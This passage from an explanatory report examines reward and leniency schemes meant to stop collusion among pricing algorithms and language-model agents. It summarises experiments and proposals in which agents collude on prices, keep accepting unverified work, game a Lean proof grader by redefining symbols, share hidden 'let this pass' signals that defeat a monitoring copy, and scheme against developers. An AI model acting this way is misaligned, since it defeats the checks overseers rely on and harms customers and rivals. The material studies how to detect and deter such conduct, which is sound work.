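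Which seller switches also matters. The general result holds, up to a constant factor, for any seller in the lower half by profit. If the most profitable seller switches, the price can stay near 1, because the others may be keeping each other's prices high with threats that don't depend on that seller. But if M sellers switch to no-regret algorithms, the price is at most about M/e^(M−1), or 0.09 for five sellers, regardless of what they earned before.

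The bound for a single seller assumes that the other algorithms keep the strategies they had before the switch. Collina and colleagues show that prices can again stay close to 1, however many sellers there are, if the other algorithms can recognise the no-regret seller and work out a new equilibrium around it. A principal that plants such a seller in a market should therefore make it hard to recognise.

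### What a learning algorithm has to experience

A firm can respond to a leniency programme the day after reading about it, but a Q-learning seller responds only to profits it has experienced. The principal therefore has to put the rule in force while the seller is still learning. If a company stopped updating its pricing software before the rule took effect, the rule won't affect the prices the software chooses.

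Even a seller that is still learning has to undercut often enough to discover that it is protected. In the order-book experiment, sellers chose moves at random 90% of the time at first and about 3% by the end of a million periods. When both charge the same high price, two of each seller's six possible moves are price cuts deep enough to win the book. By the end, each seller therefore made such a cut at random only about once in 115 periods. The sellers didn't observe the book and had to infer its value from their profits.

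Top-ups are harder to discover, because a seller has to cut its price and then hold it while its rival retaliates. If a seller has learned to join price wars and picks at random from 15 prices 10% of the time, it would choose a particular low price twice in a row by chance about once in 22,500 periods. Banerjee gave the Q-learning sellers more help than the later ones by letting them observe whether the rule was on, who had cut first and at what price, and by training them for about 25 million periods with the rule in force. Sellers need less luck with the order book because one cut secures five periods of demand.

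Each experience also changes a seller's estimate only a little. With a typical learning rate of 0.15, about a fifth of the old estimate remains after ten trials. If the principal controls the training, it could speed up learning by adding examples of protected undercutting, much as CURB adds examples of undercutting that goes unpunished. The protected examples, in which a seller keeps its customers through a price war, would be accurate from the day the order book opened, while CURB's are inaccurate until rivals stop retaliating.

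## Tests with language-model agents

Unlike a Q-learning seller, a language-model agent can respond to a rule as soon as it reads it, so researchers can test a reporting scheme by describing it to the agents and seeing whether they still collude. In the most direct test, Liu and colleagues offered agents money for reporting each other.

### Paid reports among robots

Liu and colleagues designed their scheme for robots and vehicles controlled by language models. Each agent locks an honesty deposit in a smart contract when it joins, and gets the money back when it leaves unless the manager finds that it colluded. The manager announces that colluders lose their deposits if someone reports them and that the first valid report earns a reward, but it doesn't explicitly forbid collusion.

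An agent that wants to report its partners takes these steps:

1. It tells the manager how many agents are colluding, without naming them, and gives a payment address that it will use only once. A ring signature hides which member of a chosen group sent the message.
2. The manager pays the reward into a new smart contract, and the reporter adds a reporting deposit as large as its honesty deposit.
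3. The reporter names the colluders and describes their plan.
4. The manager watches the accused agents. If they act as the report predicted, the contract pays the reporter. If they don't, the reporter loses its reporting deposit.

The manager also confiscates the reporter's honesty deposit, so that the reporter looks as guilty as its partners, and makes up the loss through the reward. With three colluders and honesty deposits of 1,000, the contract pays the reporter 3,000, of which 1,000 replaces its lost deposit and 2,000 is gain. Other agents can see from the public contract that the manager paid the promised reward, but not which agent received it.

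The tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and measured the share of agents that colluded. With no deposit, every agent colluded. A larger deposit raises both the penalty and the reward, and it reduced collusion in all three models. How large the deposit had to be depended on the model and on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are.

| Temperature | Deposit needed to end or nearly end collusion |
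|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 for Gemini, 2,000 for DeepSeek |
| 0.5 | 2,500 for DeepSeek |
| 1 | 3,000 to 4,000 for all three models |

Liu and colleagues then removed one part of the scheme at a time.

| Model and deposit | Collusion under the full scheme | Part removed | Collusion without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4, 500 | 53% | Reward | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 1,000 | 63% | Anonymity | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 4,000 | near 0% | Reward | 53% |

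For ChatGPT, most of the effect came from the threat of losing the deposit, which alone cut collusion from 100% to 67%. Adding the reward cut it by a further 14 points. For DeepSeek, the reward mattered much more at high deposits, because without it collusion rose again once the deposit passed 3,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that punishment can't deter collusion for long without a reward.

The rebound may have another cause, because the reward is also how a reporter recovers its own deposit. If removing the reward also removed this refund, a reporter would have paid the full penalty, and a larger deposit would have made reporting less attractive, as in the reporting game with φ = 1. The rebound could also be due to chance, since Liu and colleagues describe it only for DeepSeek and don't say how many trials each rate is based on.

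The result for anonymity fits the theory that fear of retaliation keeps colluders quiet. But the scheme protects a reporter less well than Liu and colleagues claim. They calculate that an adversary has a one-in-ten chance of guessing who reported in a ring of ten agents, which is true for an outsider who knows nothing else. In their tests only two to five agents colluded, so a loyal colluder had between one and four likely suspects. Liu and colleagues timed the signatures, at 0.04 milliseconds each, but didn't have colluders try to identify a reporter.

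### What the proof covers

Liu and colleagues also claim to prove that reporting strictly dominates collusion if the honesty deposit is large enough. The table shows what an agent in a colluding pair gains or loses, compared with honest work, when both deposits are 1,000.

| The agent's choice | Partner colludes and stays silent | Partner colludes and reports first | Partner drops the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
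| Collude and stay silent | Gain from collusion | −1,000 | 0 |
| Report | 1,000 | −1,000 or worse | −1,000 |

The proof compares reporting with staying silent only when the partner stays silent, so it doesn't establish that reporting is a dominant strategy. In that case, reporting is better if collusion brings in less than 1,000, which shows that silence by both isn't an equilibrium. But an agent gains nothing by reporting if its partner has already reported. If the partner drops the plan, the manager sees no collusion and the reporter loses its deposit.

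Liu and colleagues don't expect colluders to drop the plan, because the colluders will have taken bonds from each other, and any member who pulls out would forfeit its bond to the reporter. This protects the reporter only if the colluders exchanged bonds on those terms.

The proof also assumes that every reporter receives the full reward, but the contract pays only the first. If five colluders all reported, each would gain 4,000 under the proof's assumption, or 20,000 in total. Under the contract, if each were equally likely to be first, each would have a one-in-five chance of gaining 4,000 and would otherwise lose 1,000, which averages zero. An agent that expected this would have no reason to join the group, so the scheme could deter collusion even without a dominant strategy.

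The required deposit depends on how much colluders could earn. Suppose n of them take all M tasks between them, at a profit of u per task. Each earns Mu/n, while a reporter collects n − 1 deposits, so reporting pays more if

D ≥ Mu/(n(n − 1)).

For a pair, this gives the paper's bound of M/2 times the profit per task. The simulation had 1,000 tasks and paid 100 for each completed task. Liu and colleagues state no cost per task, and they report an income of about 7,000 for an honest agent, which matches about 70 tasks at 100 each with nothing subtracted. If the profit per task is 100, the deposit has to be at least 50,000 for a pair and 5,000 for a group of five. The deposit of 1,000 would meet the bound for a pair only if the profit per task were 2 or less. The deposit of 2,000 that they recommend, and describe as in line with their bound, would meet it only if the profit were 4 or less.

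Reporting may still have been the better choice in the simulation, because the bound assumes that two agents capture every task. With a reward of 1,000, a member of a pair does better by reporting unless collusion would gain it more than ten extra tasks. But the experiment didn't meet the theorem's condition, so it can't confirm the theorem. The Gemini agents stopped colluding when the deposit was a fiftieth of the required size, so they were evidently responding to something other than the worst case in the proof.

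### Reporters that the researchers supplied

In the main simulation, ten agents chose tasks from a shared pool. Two to five of them colluded: either they left tasks for each other so that outsiders got fewer, or one of them physically blocked the others. A blocking pair reduced the share of tasks completed from 70.5% to 62.3%. With a reporter in the group, the share returned to 70.5%.

The researchers decided in advance that one colluder would report. Each condition with a true reporter averaged exactly 1.0 reports over 1,000 repetitions, and each condition with two added false accusers averaged exactly 3.0. The simulation therefore shows what happens after a report, but not whether an agent would choose to make one.

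The manager also accepted the one true report and rejected both false ones every time. False accusers lost only their 1,000 deposit, ending with about 6,000 instead of 7,000. The limit on false reports becomes a problem only when the manager sometimes believes them, which the simulation never tested.

The share of completed tasks is also a poor measure of the harm. When colluders monopolised tasks, completion rose slightly, to between 71.7% and 73.5%, though the agents they shut out were worse off. Blocking by five agents raised completion too, to 72.3%, because the colluders did enough work themselves to hide the disruption.

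Liu and colleagues also compared their scheme with two defences that detect misbehaving agents after an attack has begun. They used eight sets of test questions and expressed accuracy as a percentage of the score without an attack. With one of the other defences, accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions fell to 43% before recovering to 84%. With the reporting scheme, accuracy was exactly 100% on every set, with every model and against every attack.

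These scores look assumed rather than measured. Language models' answers vary from run to run, so a real test on a hundred sampled questions would be unlikely to produce the same figure every time. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to their scheme stopping attacks before they start, but the comparison needed to test whether it does. Their explanation is also doubtful because in these attacks some agents try to mislead the rest, and an agent set on giving wrong answers may not care about its deposit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme may work less well against irrational agents.

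A small test with real machines comes closer to showing what agents would choose. Two robot arms competed to pick up two red blocks while a robot car patrolled nearby. The left arm offered the car a share of its profit for blocking the right arm, and the car started an auction between them. After the researchers introduced the reporting rule, the models controlling the machines said they wouldn't collude, and several were ready to report others for the reward. Liu and colleagues describe these reactions but don't count them, and an agent that promises not to collude while the manager is listening may still do it.

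### Penalties after collusion has formed

Agents that have colluded for some time may respond to a penalty differently from agents that read about it before they start. Cahyono tested this with three newer models in the joint-task game, where two agents learn to accept each other's work without the complete log that the rule requires. He let each pair play until both agents had done this in two episodes, then saved their history. He then resumed each history several times, changing one thing each time. The test used 15 histories for each model and 1,325 runs in total.

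In two versions, any acceptance without the complete log carried a 10-point penalty. In one, the agents saw only their lower reward, while in the other they also saw an audit message that named the violation. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents still accepted.

| Change to the game | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
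| 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops and both memories are empty | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty alone had no reliable effect. Even for GPT-6-Luna, collusion fell in only 6 of the 15 histories. With the audit message, GPT-6-Luna's collusion fell in all 15, but the other two models changed much less.

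The penalty was also small. If 87% of the work is correct, as it was for the model Luo and colleagues tested, an unverified acceptance earns 8.7 − 10 = −1.3 points on average, and a rejection earns 1.3. The penalty made following the rule the better choice, but only by 2.6 points per verdict, and the agents had just four episodes to notice.

Both agents were liable for their own acceptances, and neither could escape the penalty or earn anything by reporting the other, so the experiment tests penalties but not leniency. It can't show whether these pairs would have stopped colluding if the first agent to report could have escaped the penalty or earned a reward.

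Changing the payoffs may not be enough to stop agents that already collude. When the rewards stopped, the future gain V fell to zero, so neither agent had anything to lose by going back to the rule, but DeepSeek and Gemini agents hardly changed their behavior. One DeepSeek agent wrote in its private reasoning, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." It had come to regard accepting as the rule, so an offer of immunity for reporting collusion might have had no effect. Pairs that had openly agreed to accept each other's work, and so had an agreement they could report, also kept accepting it after the rewards stopped without notice.

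Learning algorithms respond to penalties differently. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which Q-learning platforms incurred a penalty when their prices exceeded the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty rose and nearly disappeared when it was large. The algorithms didn't need the penalty explained to them because they only adjusted to their payoffs.

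Cahyono also replaced one colluder with a fresh agent, which bears on the idea of giving agents new partners so that they lose less by reporting. When the rewards had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining colluder still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the rewards continued, collusion often returned. It formed within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the replacement was a different model.

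A newcomer would be a good informer in its first episodes because it has seen its partner break the rule, hasn't broken it itself and faces no penalty. The principal would have to ask early, before the newcomer also learned to accept.

Emptying both agents' memory ended collusion in every history, but it would also erase anything they could have reported. The best remedy in this game was to make the rule possible to follow. After Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs could get through, colluding agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. A principal should try this before paying for reports, though it won't help where agents break a rule they could easily have followed.

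### Public sanctions in a simulated market

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to sell, and prices fall as total supply rises. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of language-model agents running firms in such a market with several products. Earlier research found that such agents learn to divide the products between them.

A small example shows why this is profitable. Suppose two firms can each sell two products that cost nothing to make, and the price of each product is 12 minus the total quantity of it on offer. If both firms sell both products, each sells 4 units of each at a price of 4 and earns 32 in total. If each firm keeps to one product, it sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36. Customers then pay 50% more per unit, and the firms don't need to communicate for this to happen.

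The researchers compared a market with no rule against collusion, one with a ban in the agents' instructions, and one with public sanctions. In the third, a published document defined violations and their penalties and explained how a firm could return to good standing. One program looked for evidence of collusion in the market's public results, and another applied the document's penalties and recorded them in a permanent log. Neither program directly changed the firms' decisions.

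Sanctions reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs in each condition. The average score on the researchers' scale of collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. The runs covered six pairings of models, three of them between different models, so the effect doesn't come from a single model.

Penalties worked here but mostly failed in Cahyono's experiment, possibly because the firms could read in advance what would trigger a penalty, whereas Cahyono's agents saw only an unexplained loss of points. GPT-6-Luna's response to the audit message supports this explanation, but DeepSeek and Gemini mostly ignored the same message. Cahyono also points out that the market study intervened while collusion was forming, whereas his pairs had already settled into it. The two experiments also differed in their tasks, models and penalties, so we can't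 tell from them which difference mattered.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also didn't need an informer, because anyone looking at the market's results can see that each firm has stopped selling one of the products. Their success is good evidence for public sanctions where collusion is visible in this way. It is much weaker evidence for sanctions against secret agreements, which are the reason to pay for reports.

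### Objections from an unpaid minority

Some agents object to rule-breaking even when nobody offers them a reward. Google DeepMind researchers observed this in a swarm of 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents had 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They could post on a bulletin board, message each other and study every accepted proof in a shared library. They were instructed not to cheat and warned that any attempt would be rejected and earn no credit.

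After the swarm had solved 37 problems honestly, one agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture. The conjecture's text stayed the same but now meant something trivially true, and the grader accepted the proof. The platform automatically added the proof to the library, where other agents studied the trick. Within half an hour, the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

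| Response | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated and dismissed the rule | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Objected or reported | 24% |
| Didn't notice | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating, 24 opposed it and 14 joined in. Some of the 24 wrote to the organisers, while others warned their peers, demanded that the cheats lose their credit or staged a boycott, so there may have been fewer than 24 formal complaints. One agent built a test file to confirm the flaw, chose not to exploit it and named the method in a bug report. The organisers could have checked this report in minutes by running the same test.

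The agents believed that their complaints were going to the organisers, but the researchers read them only after the run. Some agents that had at first refused to cheat changed their minds when they saw others go unpunished. One reasoned that the threatened penalty "now appears to be a bluff". Reports that bring no response can weaken the rule they are meant to support, just as a principal's broken promises can.

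The instruction not to cheat didn't stop the 14 cheats, but it may have influenced the 24 objectors. There was no comparison with a swarm without the instruction, so the figures don't quite support The Next Web's conclusion that it failed entirely.

Unlike members of a colluding pair, the objectors gave up no share of the profit by reporting. Each problem went permanently to the first agent that submitted an accepted proof, so cheating left fewer problems for everyone else, and reporting it might have given objectors another chance at the problems the cheats had taken. The cheats also hadn't agreed on anything with each other. They had picked up the method from the library. The swarm therefore shows that bystanders and rivals may report cheating without a reward, but it doesn't show that a cheat would report its partners.

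Bystanders can report only what they can see. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a paper on machines that report wrongdoing, calls reporting on other agents perhaps the hardest case to argue for, because it isn't clear how much one agent learns about another's behaviour. In the swarm, the evidence was in a library open to every agent, and most still missed it. Two agents colluding over a private channel would be much harder to catch.

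The same paper raises the question of who would be liable if a machine wrongly accused somebody or sent confidential information to the wrong place. European law protects human whistleblowers, but it is unclear whether it also covers people who delegate the reporting to an AI agent. A company that wants its agents to report collusion would therefore do well to give them one authorised channel and make sure somebody reads the reports.

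### Proposals for leniency among AI agents

Idowu and colleagues want platforms to give immunity to the first agent that abandons a collusive pattern and hands over its logs. That agent should also keep its earnings or even increase them. Later or incomplete reports would earn smaller benefits. For agents that aren't part of the collusion, they propose three roles:

- *Peer agents* do their ordinary work and collect a bounty if they flag suspicious conduct and an overseer confirms it.
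- *Shadow agents* watch messages, prices or shared memory without taking part, and earn rewards only for detecting collusion.
- *Adversarial agents* deliberately disturb the system to see whether the others keep coordinating.

Researchers have tested parts of this programme, though often with people or simpler algorithms, or without a reward.

| Proposal | Closest test | Difference from the proposal |
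|---|---|---|
| Immunity for the first reporter | Liu and colleagues, with language-model agents | The main simulation fixed in advance who reported |
| Protection for the first to abandon collusion | Banerjee, with pricing algorithms | Sellers cut prices and reported nothing |
| Smaller benefits for later reports | Landeo and Spier, with people | No AI agents took part |
| Bounties for peers | Google DeepMind's swarm | Nobody paid the objectors or answered them |
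| Disturbing the system to test coordination | Cahyono, with language-model agents | The researcher made the changes, not another agent |

Graduated benefits could be harder to get right than Idowu and colleagues suggest because, as with cartels, reducing the penalty for the second to report also weakens the incentive to report first. If an AI platform keeps complete logs, one report may be enough to locate the evidence, which would favour the first-reporter rule.

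Idowu and colleagues warn that peer agents may also neglect their own work if they spend time monitoring others. In the swarm, for example, the agent that filed the bug report then quit the simulation, and others stopped working in protest. Paying a bounty might encourage more neglect, particularly if agents can earn more from reporting than from their assigned tasks.

The joint-task game could provide the missing test of leniency. An experimenter would give each agent its own reward, let it report its partner, and resume the same saved history under different rules. Suppose four episodes remain, so that V is about 30, and the penalty is 40 with a one-in-ten chance of detection. By the reporting game's inequality, immunity is worth only 4, so a self-interested agent shouldn't report for immunity alone, but it should if it also receives a reward above 26. The principal would have to take back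 the pair's gains and pay less than 40 to keep them from staging the offence and sharing the reward.

Running the test with rewards of 0, 20 and 35 would show whether language-model agents respond to the size of the payment. If they reported equally often at every level, the wording of the rule would probably matter more than the money. If they didn't report even at 35, the experimenter could ask them whether they had accepted work without a log, to find out whether they were protecting their partner or saw nothing to report.

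## Agents that share goals, weights or identity

Reporting schemes are designed for agents that care only about their own payoffs. AI agents may not fit this description, because two of them may pursue the same goal, belong to the same owner, or run on the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it responds). An agent that reports its partner may then damage something it values.

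### An agent that counts its partner's losses

Suppose an agent gives weight α to its partner's payoff. At α = 0 it is selfish, and at α = 1 it values its partner's payoff as much as its own. If it reports a silent partner, the partner loses the future gain V and pays the penalty F for certain instead of with probability p, which leaves it (1 − p)F + V worse off. By the reporting game's inequality, the agent's own net gain is R + (p − φ)F − V − L. It therefore reports only if

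R + (p − φ)F − V − L > α[(1 − p)F + V].

This condition extends the reporting game and is not a published result. With R = F = 20, p = 0.1, φ = 0, V = 5 and L = 0, reporting raises the agent's payoff by 17 and lowers its partner's by 23, so the agent reports only if α is below 17/23, or about 0.74.

The reward in this example equals the partner's penalty, as it does when the principal gives the reporter its partner's deposit. At α = 1 this reward cancels out, because the agent values the 20 it receives as much as the 20 its partner loses. The condition then reduces to pF > V. With these numbers, the penalty would have to exceed 50, and at that level the pair would do better to stop colluding anyway.

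The table shows how small α must be for the agent to report if the reward is always the partner's deposit.

| Deposit | α must be below, with p = 0.1 | α must be below, with no inspections (p = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 100 | no limit up to 1 | 0.90 |

Without inspections, no deposit is large enough to make an agent report its partner when α = 1. The principal could add its own money to the reward, but at F = 20 such an agent reports only if the reward exceeds 30 (or 26 with p = 0.1), and the pair could profit from any reward above 20 by staging offences.

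Rivalry has the opposite effect. If the agent gains from its partner's losses, α is negative, and in this example immunity alone is enough to make it report once α falls below about −0.13. A principal may therefore gain more by pairing agents that compete for the same jobs than by raising the reward.

### Copies that expect to choose alike

Copies of one model don't necessarily share a goal. Two copies each told to maximise their own profit are competitors, but two copies told to get a project approved may both prefer to hide its faults.

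Even selfish copies can be hard to divide, because they are likely to respond to the same situation in the same way. In the earlier example with immunity and a reward of 11 for the first reporter, an agent got 21 if it alone reported, 20 if both stayed silent, 5.5 on average if both reported, and −10 if only its partner reported. Reporting was a dominant strategy. The conclusion that the agent should report relies on causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only the effects of its choice. Its choice doesn't affect what its partner does.

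An agent that treats its copy's choice as tied to its own sees only two possible outcomes, 20 if both stay silent and 5.5 if both report, so it stays silent. Evidential decision theory can lead to this answer because the agent's choice is evidence of what its copy will choose. Functional decision theory leads to it by treating both choices as results of the same computation. Even if the tie is imperfect, silence is better in this example as long as the agent thinks its copy is more than about 68% likely to match whichever choice it makes.

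With a perfect tie, such an agent would report only if the reward exceeded 40. The condition for α = 1 gives the same figure, so a selfish copy that reasons this way needs as large a reward as one that fully shares its partner's interests. Again, the pair could profit from a reward that large by staging offences.

A principal can weaken the link between the copies' decisions by putting the copies in different positions. For example, it could pick one at random and offer only that one the chance to report. No other copy then faces the same decision, so the chosen copy compares 21 for reporting with 20 for staying silent, and reports. But if it follows the policy it would have wanted before the draw, it stays silent, because a policy of reporting when chosen earns 5.5 on average and a policy of silence earns 20.

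It is unclear how often language models reason in any of these ways. In Cahyono's experiment, collusion usually returned even when a different model replaced one of the partners, so agents don't need the same weights to collude.

### Whether diversity breaks collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that developers can prevent collusion even among superintelligent AI systems. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. It is fragile among many systems with different training, knowledge and roles, particularly if some have the job of finding fault with the others and a single defector can expose the rest. Developers can also limit communication and have systems answer each question without memory of the last. Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to do much of this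 anyway, because varied proposals and independent critics improve the answers. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which restates his argument, assumes that developers can control what information each system receives.

Variety among critics makes a fault more likely to be exposed. If each of ten critics has a 20% chance of exposing it, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 89%. If all ten are copies that always choose alike, the chance is still 20%.

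Critics reply that systems far more intelligent than their designers may find ways to cooperate that the designers didn't foresee. For example, each might predict how the others reason and cooperate only with those it expects to do the same. Agents with an α of zero could still cooperate, because two systems with unrelated goals may both prefer sharing control to being shut down.

Drexler answers that he claims only that some designs prevent collusion, so one failed design doesn't refute him. This is logically correct, but a developer still has to know which designs work, and nobody can yet test them on superintelligent systems. The practical objections are more pressing. Communication is hard to limit for agents that work over the internet, and large language models learn from much of the same text. Companies also run many copies of a few general models, rather than the varied, specialised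 systems he favours. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents adapted from one base model are more likely to settle on the same collusive strategy.

His proposal is also hard to combine with rewards for reporting, because an agent with no memory of earlier tasks can't report on them. Critics that examine the work itself avoid this problem because they don't need to have taken part in the offence.

### An experiment with unequal sellers

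Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether differences between language-model sellers reduce collusion on prices. They used a model of repeated competition to make two predictions. A short-sighted seller should undercut its rival because it gives little weight to a later price war. If one seller can't see the other's past prices, the better-informed seller should undercut because its rival may not notice.

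The two-seller market from the section on pricing algorithms illustrates the second prediction. Each period, a seller earns 36 from collusion, 40 from undercutting a loyal rival and 32 from competition. If the rival always notices a price cut and then competes permanently, collusion lasts when the seller's discount factor is at least 0.5. If the rival has only a 50% chance of noticing a cut in each period, Keppo and colleagues' formula raises the threshold to about 0.67. With a 25% chance, the threshold is 0.8.

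In the experiment, most sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They had information on their production cost but not on how demand depended on price, so they had to learn this from their own sales and, in most conditions, the rival's past prices. The prompt gave each seller a discount factor, which was 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for short-sighted ones. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. The competitive price for two sellers was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92.

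| Two sellers | Average price | Rise above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | about 0% |
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Models with 32 and 14 billion weights | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and a Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Language model and a Q-learning seller that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |

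Different horizons and unequal data both weakened collusion, as predicted, but didn't end it. Different model sizes had little effect, because the larger model led in setting a high price and the smaller one followed. To weaken collusion, differences between agents therefore have to affect their goals or what they can observe, and buying a smaller model as the second agent may achieve little.

Keppo and colleagues also tested larger groups of patient sellers and report price rises of 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. They measured every rise against the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price would be lower with more sellers. The following comparison uses their demand formula with the other settings unchanged.

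| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Rise above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

By this measure, groups of four raised prices about as much as pairs did, so adding sellers reduced collusion less than the published percentages suggest. The figure for groups of five is less certain because those sellers never settled on a common price and the average uses the lowest price in the last period.

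The experiment doesn't test α, because every seller was told to maximise its own profit. The patient pair colluded for the future gain V. The experiment also offered no reward for reporting, but if differences between agents reduce V, a smaller reward should be enough to get an agent to report.

### What an AI agent can lose or gain

A fine takes money that a person wanted to spend, but a "penalty" for an AI agent can be several things, each with a different effect on behaviour.

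| Penalty or reward | How it can change behaviour | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A score in training | Training makes low-scoring behaviour rarer | Training has ended, or the agent learns to avoid detection instead |
| A number in a prompt | The model follows an instruction to increase it | The model gives other instructions or habits more weight |
| Money held by the owner | The owner chooses, instructs or retrains its agents | The owner earns more from collusion or can't control the agent |
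| A promise about the agent's future | The agent acts to obtain something that matters to its goals | The agent has no lasting goals or doubts the promise |

A number in a prompt can have a large effect even if nothing happens to the model afterwards. When Keppo and colleagues changed the discount factor for both sellers from 0.95 to 0, the sellers' price fell from 1.80 to the competitive level. The deposits in Liu and colleagues' simulated trials worked the same way. These results show how a model acts when instructed to care about a payoff, but not whether it would give up anything for that payoff without such instructions.

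Some sanctions work even on an agent that cares about nothing. Idowu and colleagues suggest cutting off an agent's tools, memory or communication channels, or confining it to low-value jobs. Repeat offenders could be banned permanently. An agent that has lost its private channel can't use it to collude, whatever its goals, but the threat of removing the channel deters only an agent or owner with something to lose.

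### Resets, forks and the owner's liability

A banned agent may return under another name. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that changes 1% of a sanctioned model's parameters and deploys it as a new version. Nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a different agent.

Suppose a ban costs an owner 4 per job, or 36 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. If the owner can relaunch the agent under a new name for 1, the ban costs the owner only 1. Leniency becomes just as weak, because immunity from the ban is also worth no more than 1. A deposit is a better deterrent, as it was against computing services that might change their names.

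After a reset, the penalty can also fall on an agent other than the offender. If an agent colludes and its owner then restores a copy saved before the offence, that copy has no record of it. If an owner forks an agent into copies that work separately, punishing one fork may leave another with the profits, and one fork could report another to collect the reward for their owner.

When penalties are monetary, a common owner can make α equal to 1 even if the agents themselves are selfish. If both members of a colluding pair belong to one company, giving one agent the other's deposit only moves money between the company's accounts. The principal should therefore treat agents with a common owner as one party when it pays rewards, and it needs to verify who owns them. A company whose own agents collude against it can't fine them without fining itself, so it has to rely on training, instructions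 and restrictions.

The penalty should fall on the owner when the owner chose the agent, could have restrained it and keeps its profits. Idowu and colleagues warn that this may be unfair if the collusion emerged from behaviour the owner never programmed. As a compromise, the principal could always take back the gains from collusion but fine owners only if they ignored warnings or skipped reasonable tests.

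Leniency must then cover the owner too. If a company has to pay 20 whenever its agent reports an offence, it will prefer agents that keep quiet and may train them to do so. Immunity for the first reporter's owner gives the company a reason to want an agent that reports quickly.

### Paying AI systems to disclose

An owner's financial gains or losses can't motivate an AI system that is working against its owner. Researchers use the term "schemer" for a system that secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes paying such systems to reveal what they know.

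Collusion signals are among the things worth rewarding a model for revealing. A developer may have one copy of a model check another's work even though it trusts neither. If the copies share a hidden signal that means "let this pass", the check is useless, and the model may be the only source of evidence that the signal exists.

The proposal targets systems too weak to seize power themselves. Such a system will soon be replaced by a more capable model that may have different goals. An early schemer that cares about its own fate gains little by helping its successor, and one with wider aims can't be sure that its successor shares them. Both V and α may therefore be small. Redwood Research also suggests changing the training between generations to make shared goals less likely.

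The payment would be a donation to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI system's interests, since the system can't sign a contract or sue. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the system had done what it agreed to do. The company would have to preserve records of what the system did, and probably preserve its weights too.

The main difficulty is making the company's promise believable. A model normally retains no memory of a negotiation once it ends, but the company has a record of everything the model revealed and could use it to retrain the model. Researchers also often tell models false things in tests, so a genuine offer may look like another test. Redwood Research suggests that companies agree never to lie when a prompt contains a special marker that only they can produce.

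The earlier calculation about broken promises shows that doubt can greatly increase the reward a model needs before it will report. Suppose again that F = 20, p = 0.1 and V = 5, and that a reporter receives the full penalty if the promise is false. A model that thinks the promise is 90% likely to be kept needs a reward above about 5.6. At 50% it needs more than 26, and at 10% more than 210. Raising the offer may not solve the problem, because an implausibly large offer can arouse suspicion.

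*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) addresses the same problem of credibility. Proposals range from contracts that courts would enforce for the AI system's benefit to schemes that rely on particular people keeping their word. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025) also treats credibility as a main obstacle. The *Taxonomy* itself is more optimistic about credibility and gives other barriers more weight. For example, a company may have no authority to promise what the system wants, such as a share of resources in the distant future. Different copies of a model may also act on different goals, so one copy's agreement may not bind the rest.

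The *Taxonomy* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon. For example, a company could ask a model it has withdrawn from service to identify passages in its old records where copies of it colluded to sabotage research. The withdrawn model has no future gain from collusion to protect, and the company can check each passage and pay at once.

A confession of bad intentions is worth less without evidence. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Making deals with early schemers* pointed out that it wouldn't convince sceptics, and suggested paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence. Otherwise a model with nothing to disclose could collect the payment by claiming to be a schemer. Redwood Research presents the proposal as untested, and recommends trying real deals with models that researchers have trained to hide their abilities.

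### Training a model to confess

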